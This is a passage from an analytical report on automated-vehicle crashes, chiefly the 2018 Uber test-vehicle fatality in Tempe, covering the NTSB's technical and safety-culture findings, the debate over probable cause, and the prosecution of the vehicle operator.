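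NHTSA opened a new defect investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit vehicles at scenes where emergency crews were working. The Culver City crash was the earliest of the 11 on its initial list. The agency had far more evidence than in its first investigation, which had covered 43,781 cars and begun with a single death. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role. It concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak given how freely they could use the automation, although it had accepted an earlier version of that system as a sufficient safeguard in 2017.

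Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autosteer. It did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but conceded in its recall notice that the system's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent alerts and extra checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and it suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still switch Autosteer on outside those highways, which the NTSB had asked Tesla to prevent in 2017.

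NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the new software had continued to crash. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and they could easily reverse that part.

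## Tempe, 2018: what the NTSB found when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The SUV belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing an automated driving system and testing it on public roads. The person at the wheel was a 44-year-old vehicle operator whom Uber paid to supervise the car, rather than a customer as in the Tesla crashes.

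The prototype drove itself only on routes that Uber had mapped, and the NTSB described its intended automation as Level 4. While the system was in development, Uber expected it to make mistakes and relied on the operator to catch them. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

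### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling north in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left. Uber's software combined radar, cameras and *lidar*, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. It assigned each object it detected to a class, such as vehicle or bicycle. It then predicted the object's path from its recent movement and from what objects of that class usually do. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from data that Uber supplied:

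| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the lane to the left |
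| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; software detects an emergency but withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
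| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

The software slowed the car near the end for a right turn at the next junction, not to avoid Herzberg.

Each time the class changed, the software discarded her recorded positions and treated her as a new object. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the SUV, because vehicles and bicycles usually keep to their lane. Neither prediction put her in the SUV's path, although she was walking toward it the whole time.

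The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB listed this among the reasons the software failed to predict Herzberg's path, and many news reports focused on it. In *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*, Brad Templeton (2019) corrected his own earlier coverage and argued that this flaw played no role. It affected only objects classified as pedestrians, and the software never classified Herzberg as one, probably because she was pushing a bicycle. One sentence in the NTSB's report attributes the misclassification to the lack of a crosswalk, but the Board's fuller description of the software supports Templeton. He considered the discarded tracking history the more serious fault, because automated vehicles often misclassify objects but can still predict their paths if they keep tracking them.

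The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact and treated it as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to slow at more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or to increase its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert her. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay to stop false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently.

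After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. It therefore gave its first alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

### What an attentive operator could have done

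Tempe police calculated that the SUV could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second, with *v* for speed and *a* for deceleration (0.92 g is 29.6 feet per second squared):

stopping time = *v*/*a* = 64.5/29.6 ≈ 2.2 seconds

stopping distance = *v*²/(2*a*) = 64.5²/(2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

The NTSB considered two starting points for judging whether an attentive operator could have prevented the crash. The first was 5.6 seconds before impact, when the software first detected Herzberg and the car was about 350 feet away. But the car was still rounding a gentle curve, where even an attentive driver might not look beyond the lane. The second was 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car reached the straight, 243 feet away, just as Herzberg entered the next lane. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect her and begin responding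 in time to prevent the crash.

The Board's more exact figures, 1.9 and 3.5 seconds, are close to the time to impact minus its stopping time of 2.1 seconds. That method underestimates the margin because the time to impact assumes that the car does not brake, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Stopping distance should instead be compared with the distance to impact. The operator could have started braking as late as 70 feet away, about 1.1 seconds before impact. She therefore had about 2.7 seconds from the start of the straight and about 4.3 seconds from the first detection, which makes the case against her slightly stronger.

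By the time the software recognised the emergency, it could no longer stop the car before impact within Uber's braking limit of 0.71 g. The speeds in the log put the car about 73 feet from the point of impact at that moment. Stopping from 43.2 mph in that distance required a deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*), where *v* is speed and *d* is distance, or about 0.85 g, which the brakes could deliver. Braking immediately at 0.71 g would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, with roughly a fifth of the energy of a collision at 39 mph.

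The limit on how quickly braking could build up would have prevented even that, because at 5 metres per second cubed the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g from no braking, and it had only 1.2. If Uber had removed the one-second delay but kept both limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and quadrupled the rate at which braking could build up.

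These calculations assume that the operator could have seen Herzberg in time. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same SUV toward the site at 5 mph under the same lighting, and saw a colleague in dark clothing with a bicycle from 637 feet away. Marc Green, an expert witness on human factors, calls this test misguided in *Death By Uber Part 2* and objects to applying ordinary drivers' reaction times to someone supervising automation. His criticism of the test is reasonable, because an officer driving slowly toward a pedestrian he expects to see has a much easier task than an operator at 44 mph. But the calculation from the start of the straight requires the operator to see Herzberg from only 243 feet away.

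Green's later instalment, *Death By Uber 4*, goes further and concludes that the operator's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". The evidence does not support so strong a claim. The operator looked up about a second before impact and began steering, which suggests that she recognised the danger quickly once she was looking, though by then Herzberg was close and in the headlights. Had she been watching the road, she might have been slower to notice a dark figure farther away, but she would have had 2.7 seconds, and braking even a little late would have reduced the impact speed.

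### The protections Uber had removed

Uber had removed or weakened several other safeguards before the crash. The NTSB described them as layers of safety redundancy:

| Safeguard | Who removed or weakened it | Reason given | Change after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking | Uber disabled them whenever its ADS was on; Volvo made this possible | The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands | Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's systems on |
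| Second operator | Uber, in September and October 2017 | A new tablet simplified note-taking, and Uber could run more cars | Uber restored the second operator |
| Review of video from inside the car | Uber's managers, who seldom looked at it | None | Uber added a camera that detects when an operator looks away and alerts both her and her supervisor |
| Immediate hard braking by the ADS | Uber's developers | False alarms | Uber removed the delay and allowed braking to reduce an impact |

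Volvo simulated how its own systems would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed perfect sensors. In addition, the system's stated limit for detecting pedestrians was 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo of the same model and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

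The radar conflict was a technical problem, but Uber solved it with Volvo's help within nine months of the crash and presumably could have done so before testing at 45 mph in a city. The NTSB objected to the loss of Volvo's system and also found that Uber had switched it off "without replacing [its] full capabilities", since the ADS braked less hard and would not brake merely to soften a collision.

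When the operator began her training in 2017, each car carried two people. One sat ready to take over while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. Watching the road had not been the second person's job, but the NTSB thought that a passenger might notice a hazard and would remind the operator of her duties. The operator also seems unlikely to have played a television show throughout a shift beside a colleague, when she could be fired for using her phone.

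Templeton found the change to one operator per car baffling because Uber had 254 operators in Tempe for 40 cars, roughly enough to put two people in each. If every car ran two shifts a day, seven days a week, and each operator worked five days, Uber would have needed 40 × 2 × 2 × 7/5, or 224 people. But Uber had told the NTSB that it wanted to run more cars, and with one person in each it could nearly double the fleet without hiring.

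The cabin video is probably the most damaging evidence against Uber. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company used it to identify 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others, although its policy called for dismissal. Managers usually checked the video only after someone had reported a possible violation, so the 18 cases do not establish how common phone use was. Still, Uber knew about the problem months before the crash and had a way to look for it. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this operator's recordings. Nobody had reported her, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

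### No safety plan and few state rules

The NTSB traced these decisions to Uber's *safety culture*, the shared safety values and practices evident in how an organisation manages risk. The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was responsible for safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. Uber told operators about the phone ban during training and in a booklet, but never asked them to sign it separately.

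Uber required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but never tested this operator, even though her supervisor reached the scene soon after the collision. The NTSB did not think drugs had impaired her, but it used the missed test as evidence that the company did not enforce its own rules.

The clearest failure of planning concerned pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they regularly met such pedestrians. The company trained operators for this hazard on a closed course with motorised dummies, but its software did not account for it, and the company relied on a single operator to respond.

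No public body had reviewed these arrangements. Arizona's 2015 executive order allowed companies to test an automated vehicle if someone inside or outside it could direct it when necessary. A new order, signed 17 days before the crash, required companies testing without anyone in the car to declare in writing that they met certain conditions, but the state had no process for checking these declarations. Companies testing with an operator had only to obey ordinary traffic law and the transport department's general rules. Since Uber always had an operator in the car, it submitted nothing. Arizona in effect treated an operator's presence as sufficient protection and did not ask how the company kept the operator attentive.

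Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor had Uber's testing suspended. But when the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, another company could still have tested in Arizona as Uber had. California, by contrast, required a permit. Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance, which its officials said the Tempe crash had influenced, called for a second operator, or extra training for a single one, for tests above 25 mph. At the federal level, NHTSA invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California.

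### Seventy-three trips

The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console about 15 minutes before she left the garage. Streaming records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the drive. The NTSB found from cabin video that she looked down toward the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On her first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes before impact, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input from her for 19 minutes.

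To explain why a trained employee would do this, the Board turned to research on automation complacency. It cited experiments with simulated industrial plants and air traffic control, reviews of aviation crashes, and its own investigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground near Nantucket in 1995. Researchers had found that complacency depends partly on the complexity of the task, and that people miss more failures when failures are rare. Uber's engineers were therefore making the operator's job harder as they improved the software, because it failed less often.

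The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, according to the NTSB. Green counts 72 because he treats the trip that ended in the crash as the 73rd. He considers it "nonsense" to expect anyone to watch the same monotonous road with full attention for that long. This plausibly explains how she came to trust the car, but the Board had no record of how attentive she had been on the earlier trips and inferred the effect from research on other people.

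The research also explains a gradual lapse of attention better than it explains a decision to put on a television show. In experiments on complacency, people typically try to monitor a system and gradually do it less well. This operator set up her phone before the car had driven a mile that night, and the Board called her long look away on the first lap "deliberate". Complacency may still have influenced her decision, since she probably would not have done this if earlier trips had frightened her.

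About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had responded as quickly before the crash, she would have needed an alert about four seconds before impact to stop in time. The software had detected Herzberg by then but had not predicted a collision, so it did not issue an alert at that point.

### Why the NTSB put the operator first

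The NTSB made 19 findings. Eleven concern Uber's technology and management, including its improvements after the crash. Three concern NHTSA and the states, two concern the operator, and one concerns Herzberg, the pedestrian. In the remaining two, the NTSB ruled out other explanations, such as fatigue, and approved the emergency response. But the statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her ...".

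The Board named Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. It also named Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight. The level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood strongly indicated impairment. The Board did not list the city of Tempe, which had laid a brick pattern resembling a footpath across the median where she crossed. Signs there directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, 380 feet away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

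The Board did not explain the order, but its findings suggest that it reasoned from the purpose of the test. Everyone expected the prototype to fail sometimes, and the operator was there to prevent those failures from causing harm. She had a clear view and enough time to do so. Templeton defends the ruling on these grounds. He argues that every prototype has flaws that would lead to a crash if its supervisor were negligent, so anyone who blames the flaws is really objecting to supervised road testing.

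This is a good reason for not naming the software as the cause. It is a less convincing reason for ranking Uber's management below the operator, because Templeton assumes that a company can rely on its operators. The Board had found that people are very poor at monitoring automation and that Uber had done little to compensate. In its earlier report on Culver City, the Board had included Autopilot's design in the probable cause because it permitted the driver to disengage, and Uber's arrangements permitted the same thing. The most obvious differences are that the Tempe operator was a trained employee and that the evidence of phone use was much stronger. Both make her more responsible, but the NTSB does not investigate crashes to determine responsibility.

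Chairman Robert Sumwalt's opening remarks at the Board meeting fit the findings better than the order in which the Board listed the causes did. He called the actions of both the operator and the ADS "symptoms of a deeper problem", Uber's ineffective safety culture, according to the trade publication TTNews (2019). He warned other companies testing on public roads that the crash was about them too. TTNews also reported that he credited Uber with embracing the lessons and contrasted its cooperation with Tesla's conduct in an earlier investigation.

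Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg agreed with the report but added a statement objecting to calling the crash an accident, because it was "predictable and avoidable". He noted that the operator knew about the phone ban, and he attributed her behaviour to having made the trip 73 times without trouble. He gave a similar explanation for the decision by Uber's managers to remove the second operator when the cars seemed to be performing well. His explanation treats complacency as something that can affect the people who design a test as well as the person in the car. Landsberg also thought that Herzberg shared responsibility for her own safety, and he criticised NHTSA for offering only voluntary guidance.

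Green accepts almost all of the NTSB's analysis but calls its conclusion "astonishing". He suspects that the Board followed an old convention in transport safety, in which the probable cause is the event closest to the crash and everything earlier is a contributing factor. He points out that the Board applied this rule inconsistently, since Herzberg's walking into the car's path and the software's failure were just as close to the crash, and the probable cause statement omits the software's failure. Green would rank causes by how much time, knowledge and resources each party had to prevent the death, which puts both Uber and Herzberg ahead of the operator.

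Green also argues that "automation complacency" attributes the problem to the operator's state of mind when it lies in her circumstances. Saying that she stopped watching because she was complacent adds little if complacency only means that she had stopped watching. This criticism applies to careless uses of the term but not to the research, which links poorer monitoring to the automation's measurable failure rate. Green's claim that she could expect the car to warn her in good time is also weak, because Uber had trained its operators to find hazards themselves.

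Green's criterion has a drawback. If circumstances explain the operator's conduct, they may also explain her managers' conduct, since they worked under pressures of their own, and an investigator could follow the chain back indefinitely. The NTSB could have avoided this problem without excusing the operator by writing that the probable cause was both her failure to watch the road and Uber's decision to rely on a single operator whom nobody checked. Both were necessary for the crash to happen as it did, and the Board's findings support both. The wording matters outside the Board because many people read only the first clause of the probable cause statement, and Green expects most of them to conclude that the operator was to blame.

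### Re-analysing the crash as a system

Researchers have since used the Tempe crash to test methods that do not require them to choose a principal cause. In *Models and methods for collision analysis*, Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton and his colleagues applied eight methods to the crash to find one for a proposed British road collision investigation branch. They judged each against systemic, theoretical, methodological and practical criteria. They recommended the AcciMap, a diagram that arranges decisions and events by level, from government down to the road, and links them. They paired it with an Actor Map, which shows the people and organisations at each level. A 2019 RAC Foundation report from the same project, also titled *Models and methods for collision analysis*, explains that the comparison relied on expert judgment, so another group of experts might have preferred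 a different method.

Stanton and Salmon, in *Actor Map and AcciMap*, used the two recommended methods to move attention from the operator and pedestrian to the wider conditions "necessary for the collision to occur". An investigator can place Arizona's executive order, Uber's staffing decision and the operator's phone on one map without ranking them. This helps in deciding what to change, but not in deciding which factor mattered most. A method that looks for influences at every level will also usually find some at each.

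In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) separated four meanings of responsibility. A person may have a task to perform (role responsibility), help cause an outcome (causal), deserve blame for it (moral) or face legal consequences (legal). They diagrammed who had which task before the crash, then marked the tasks done late, insufficiently or not at all. Uber's weak risk analysis, for instance, led to an ADS that warned too late, which left more of the risk with the operator.

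They also listed eight of the NTSB's findings and judged that all except the emergency response had contributed causally. Only the operator's conduct led to a legal penalty, after she pleaded guilty to endangerment. They recorded Uber's liability as "not tested" in all four of its entries. The comparison shows how much causal and legal responsibility can differ, but it does not show that a court would have found Uber liable.

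Ryan and colleagues ran into the difficulty with Green's argument when they considered Uber's staff. An earlier study had described pressure to deliver and employees who felt unable to raise safety concerns. Ryan and colleagues therefore suggested that the inadequate risk analysis was possibly not voluntary, and assigned moral responsibility to Uber as an institution. They had no public information about who had made which decisions. An investigation can thus leave the people behind a company's decisions unidentified, even when a camera has recorded what the operator did.

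None of these studies provides independent evidence about what happened. Appicharla (2024) acknowledges in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, another desk-based re-analysis, that such work depends mainly on the official accident report and that hindsight can bias the analyst. The NTSB had already found the systemic causes, and the later researchers only arranged them differently.

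The NTSB can appear to favour either human error or systemic causes, depending on what one counts. Green cites a 2009 study by Holden in which the NTSB named a human as the cause in 26 of the 27 accidents it had investigated. Johnson and Holloway, in *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*, counted contributory causes as well as primary ones. Across this and related work on major American aviation accidents, they found that investigators cited organisational and other systemic factors more often than simple errors by operators such as flight crews. The results are compatible if investigators name a person first and then list several organisational failures, as the NTSB did for the Tempe crash.

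### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations, none of them to operators. It asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing an ADS on public roads (H-19-47), and to evaluate the assessments, including how companies keep operators attentive (H-19-48). It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and operator inattention (H-19-49), and to have experts review the application before granting a permit (H-19-50). It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same (H-19-51). It asked Uber to complete a *safety management system*, a formal set of procedures for identifying and controlling risk (H-19-52).

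The NTSB (2019) sent the recommendations to NHTSA in a letter dated December 11. The NTSB's public page on the case lists all six but does not include the recipients' responses. Uber had already created a safety department and hired experienced managers to run it, and it expected to have the full system in place by 2024. In December 2020, it agreed to sell the Advanced Technologies Group to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles. NHTSA's 2021 standing order gave the agency information about crashes after they happened, but did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing.

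## Tempe, 2018 to 2023: why the operator was prosecuted and Uber was not

While the NTSB worked out how to prevent another such crash, police and prosecutors in Arizona had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. They considered both Uber and the vehicle operator, Rafaela Vasquez, but charged only Vasquez. *State v. Vasquez* ended in a plea bargain in July 2023, so no trial jury heard the evidence.

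### From "difficult to avoid" to "entirely avoidable"

Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, spoke to a newspaper within days of the crash, after watching the videos from the car. Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, quoted her in their 2021 *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* as saying that it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", human or autonomous, because Herzberg came out of the shadows.

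By June 2018 her department had reached the opposite conclusion. According to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019), police said that Vasquez had been streaming a television show until about the time of the crash, which they called "entirely avoidable". The video of the crash had probably misled the chief. Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?* cites a lighting report, reviewed by the police, that a driver could have seen Herzberg from up to 1,700 feet away, even without headlights.

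Being able to see someone is different from noticing her, and a Tempe detective tried to allow for that. As Kratter and Morrison recount his work, he estimated that an ordinary driver who was not expecting a pedestrian would have noticed Herzberg from 143 feet away. He also calculated that the car needed 68.5 feet to brake to a stop from 43.5 mph, or 63.8 feet per second. The total stopping distance is the distance covered while the driver reacts plus the braking distance:

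total distance = 63.8 × reaction time + 68.5 feet

The first two rows below use his figures. The third uses the NTSB's starting point, where the road straightened 243 feet from the impact.

| Distance when the driver notices Herzberg | Reaction time | Total stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 feet | 0.5 seconds | 100 feet | Car stops 43 feet short of her |
| 143 feet | 1.25 seconds | 148 feet | Car hits her at about 12 mph |
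| 243 feet | 1.25 seconds | 148 feet | Car stops 95 feet short of her |

The detective later told a grand jury that he always used the highest reaction time in the published range, which his report gave as 0.6 to 1.25 seconds. But he had based his opinion on 0.5 seconds, which he took from Vasquez's eye movements on the video. Her lawyers called his testimony about the reaction time false. If they described his testimony accurately, the jurors heard that the crash "should have been easily avoided" but not that, under the detective's more cautious calculation, the car would still have crashed.

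The omission matters less in deciding who caused the death. An impact at 12 mph has about a tenth of the energy of an impact at 39 mph, and Herzberg would probably have survived it. The lawyers also argued that the NTSB's figure of 243 feet would have led the detective to a completely different conclusion, but by his own formula, that distance makes the crash easier to avoid.

### How Uber left the case

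Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because they had run a campaign against drunk driving with Uber, as Gizmodo's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Fatal 2018 Self-Driving Car Accident* explains. Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk replied on March 4, 2019, in a letter of about a page. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She made no decision about Vasquez. She thought the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

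Arizona law may explain why she ruled out charges against the company. Under section 13-305 of the state's criminal code, a company can commit a felony such as negligent homicide mainly in two ways. It can fail to carry out a specific duty imposed by law, or its directors or a senior manager can commit, authorise or recklessly tolerate the criminal conduct on its behalf. Prosecutors had little chance of showing the first, because Arizona had imposed hardly any specific duties on companies testing automated vehicles. In a state with a permit system, they could at least have looked for a broken permit condition.

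The second route would have required a prosecutor to show that at least one senior manager was criminally negligent and that this person's conduct caused Herzberg's death. Uber's decisions to remove the second operator, switch off Volvo's emergency braking and delay the software's own braking each had a technical or commercial justification, and different people may have made them. A safety investigator can add up small failures across a department, but a prosecutor could not combine them to prove one person's guilt. Uber could also have argued that its ban on phones forbade the conduct that led to the crash, although the company had already caught 18 operators breaking the ban, which weakens that argument.

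Another problem was that Polk reviewed evidence from the Tempe police, who had investigated the crash mainly as a traffic death. The NTSB did not publish its findings about Uber's management until eight months later. By then Maricopa County had the case back. Polk explained in her letter that the county could take it because she had cleared Uber, which removed the conflict of interest. If Maricopa's prosecutors had reconsidered Uber after reading the NTSB's report, the conflict would presumably have returned. The civil courts did not examine Uber's conduct either, because the company settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash.

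### What prosecutors had to prove

A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020, almost two and a half years after the crash. *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death* (Dungan, 2020) reported that she pleaded not guilty and would wear an ankle monitor on release.

In Arizona, a person commits negligent homicide by causing someone's death through criminal negligence. To prove causation, prosecutors must show that the death would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and must meet any further causal requirement in the statute that defines the offence. Several people's conduct can pass the but-for test. Vasquez's inattention probably passed it, and so did Herzberg's decision to cross there and, if Volvo's simulations were right, Uber's decision to disable Volvo's automatic braking. Causation alone therefore cannot explain why prosecutors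 charged only Vasquez.

Criminal negligence is the harder element to prove. The defendant must have failed to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the failure must be a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take in the situation. Ordinary carelessness, though enough for a civil claim, does not meet this standard. The dispute in Vasquez's case was over the words "in the situation". Prosecutors could compare her with a reasonable driver, or with a reasonable person whose job is to sit in a self-driving car and watch for failures.

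The detective had compared her with drivers, telling the grand jury that he was mostly concerned with "what we expect of most people", and that most people do not have such technology. Her lawyers presented this as an admission that he had ignored automation, although they conceded in a footnote that he was talking specifically about Volvo's safety system. Marc Green, the human-factors expert who criticised the NTSB's conclusion, makes the same complaint on Visual Expert, writing that the police report completely ignored how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car than when they drive.

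The lawyers went further than this research, arguing that if inattention is a typical result of automation complacency, it cannot "by definition" be a gross deviation from reasonable care. That doesn't follow, because the law asks how a reasonable person would act, which may differ from how most people act, and a common habit can still be dangerous. But the argument has some merit on whether the deviation was "gross", since it is hard to call someone's conduct far below the standard if most careful people doing the same job would eventually do much the same.

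The comparison with other monitors might not have helped Vasquez. Uber had trained her to look for hazards and told her not to use a phone, and she had no steering or braking to distract her from the road, so a jury might expect more of her than of a commuter. Her defence therefore depended heavily on what she was looking at. An ordinary driver who reads work messages at 44 mph is plainly careless. An operator has a much better excuse if her employer requires her to read them, but she has no such excuse for watching television.

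### The motion to send the case back

In July 2021, Kratter and Morrison asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. Arizona prosecutors must show a grand jury any "clearly exculpatory" evidence, meaning evidence strong enough to deter it from finding probable cause. The lawyers claimed that prosecutors had withheld such evidence and left misleading testimony uncorrected. Their account is one side's argument, and it overstates the record in places. For instance, they wrote that the NTSB was less concerned about Vasquez's conduct than about Herzberg's negligence and a series of Uber's decisions. The NTSB had not ranked its findings, and it had named Vasquez's conduct first in its probable cause.

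The lawyers' first complaint was that the jurors heard almost nothing about Uber. They said nobody told the jurors that the NTSB had published a report, that Uber had recently removed the second operator, or that people monitor automation poorly. They also said the jurors never learned that Uber had told its operators that Volvo's emergency braking was always on. If Vasquez believed this, she had some reason to think a brief glance away was safe. The lawyers attributed Uber's assurance to a series of minor accidents as cars left the garage, but the Phoenix New Times noted that they didn't explain why those accidents would have led the company to give it.

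The lawyers also objected to how closely the police had worked with Uber. Company representatives, including its liaison with law enforcement, came to the scene that night, and the police needed Uber's help to understand its technology. The detective told the grand jury that he had spoken to Uber's senior managers but not its engineers. Some dependence was unavoidable. The NTSB also based its reconstruction on Uber's data, but it used the data to examine Uber as well as the operator.

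According to the motion, a technical program manager at Uber telephoned a Tempe detective soon after the crash, and they spoke for 48 minutes. He said that Uber had dropped the second operator to accumulate miles faster, without an approved safety assessment. He said that two years before the crash he had proposed ways to keep operators attentive, but the company had rejected them because it worried about how they would look. He added that other operators had fallen asleep in their cars. The lawyers claimed that the detective neither requested the documents the manager offered nor wrote a report of the call.

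These are lawyers' summaries of an unnamed man's statements, and he accepted that Vasquez might bear some blame. But another employee, operations manager Robbie Miller, had raised similar concerns. He emailed his superiors five days before the crash to complain about frequent minor collisions and ignored safety warnings, according to press coverage that the Phoenix New Times cites. Such evidence could have been important to a case against Uber's managers. It was less clear that it would help Vasquez's defense, because proof that her employer was negligent would not show that she was careful.

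### Watching or listening

The dispute over the phones bore more directly on her guilt. Vasquez had two in the car, a work phone in a black case and a personal phone in a gold one. The police believed she was watching the talent show *The Voice* on the phone near her right knee, and the detective testified he had seen her look there at least 166 times, sometimes smiling or laughing.

Kratter and Morrison argued that he had confused the two phones. They said the cabin video showed her putting the black phone by her knee and leaving the gold one on the passenger seat until after the crash, when she picked it up to make calls. The police had found Hulu, the app streaming the show, on the gold phone but not on the black one. The lawyers said she was only listening to the show, as Uber allowed, and was looking down at Slack, a messaging app that Uber required its operators to monitor.

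The evidence about the phones is fairly strong, and if the operator's lawyers read the video correctly, the most damaging part of the prosecution's story was wrong. The explanation that she was reading Slack is weaker. Her lawyers had no log showing this, because they believed the police software in 2018 could not detect Slack messages. Just after the crash, she had told police that she was monitoring the car's self-driving interface, which was a different device. The NTSB had concluded that the phone near the centre console was her personal one. Although her lawyers said Uber let operators look away for up to five seconds to do their work, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds at a stretch on her first lap.

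The operator's lawyers accepted that she had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. Knowing which phone she was looking at would have helped a jury decide how culpable she was for looking down, and how much of the blame belonged to an employer that gave the car's only operator messages to read.

### The prosecution's answer

Tempe police said they stood behind their investigation. Kratter and Morrison (2022), in *Demand For Dismissal*, quote the prosecutors as replying that Vasquez could present her "alternative account of the events" at trial, and that the state did not have to disclose to a grand jury every theory that might help a defendant. The prosecutors did not offer their own reading of the cabin video, at least by the defence's account.

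This is a reasonable description of how grand juries work. They decide only whether there is enough evidence for a trial, and the defence can't cross-examine witnesses. But that description is a less satisfactory answer to the claim that a witness had misidentified the phone and misstated his own reaction-time figure, since a prosecutor could have checked both against the police file.

It is unclear how the judge ruled on the motion, but the indictment still stood in June 2022, when the lawyers wrote to the county's prosecutors demanding that they drop it. Such challenges rarely succeed, but the Phoenix television station ABC15 reported on one that did, in another negligent-homicide case over a 2019 crash. A Maricopa County judge found that prosecutors had not presented the evidence fairly and sent that case back to the grand jury.

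### A no-fault report in a criminal case

The motion asked for a new finding of "probable cause" and noted briefly that the NTSB's "probable cause" was not a legal conclusion. The lawyers had good reason to worry that the two would be confused. In November 2019, when the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, a spokeswoman for Maricopa's prosecutors said that they were considering all findings, including the Board's. The indictment followed nine months later. It is unknown how much the report influenced the indictment, and if the defence is right, the grand jury never heard of it.

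Federal law did not prevent prosecutors from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash. It bars Board reports only from civil actions for damages, and even then it does not stop anyone from reading them. The Board's rule against assigning blame binds only its own investigators. A prosecutor deciding whom to charge can therefore treat the report as expert advice.

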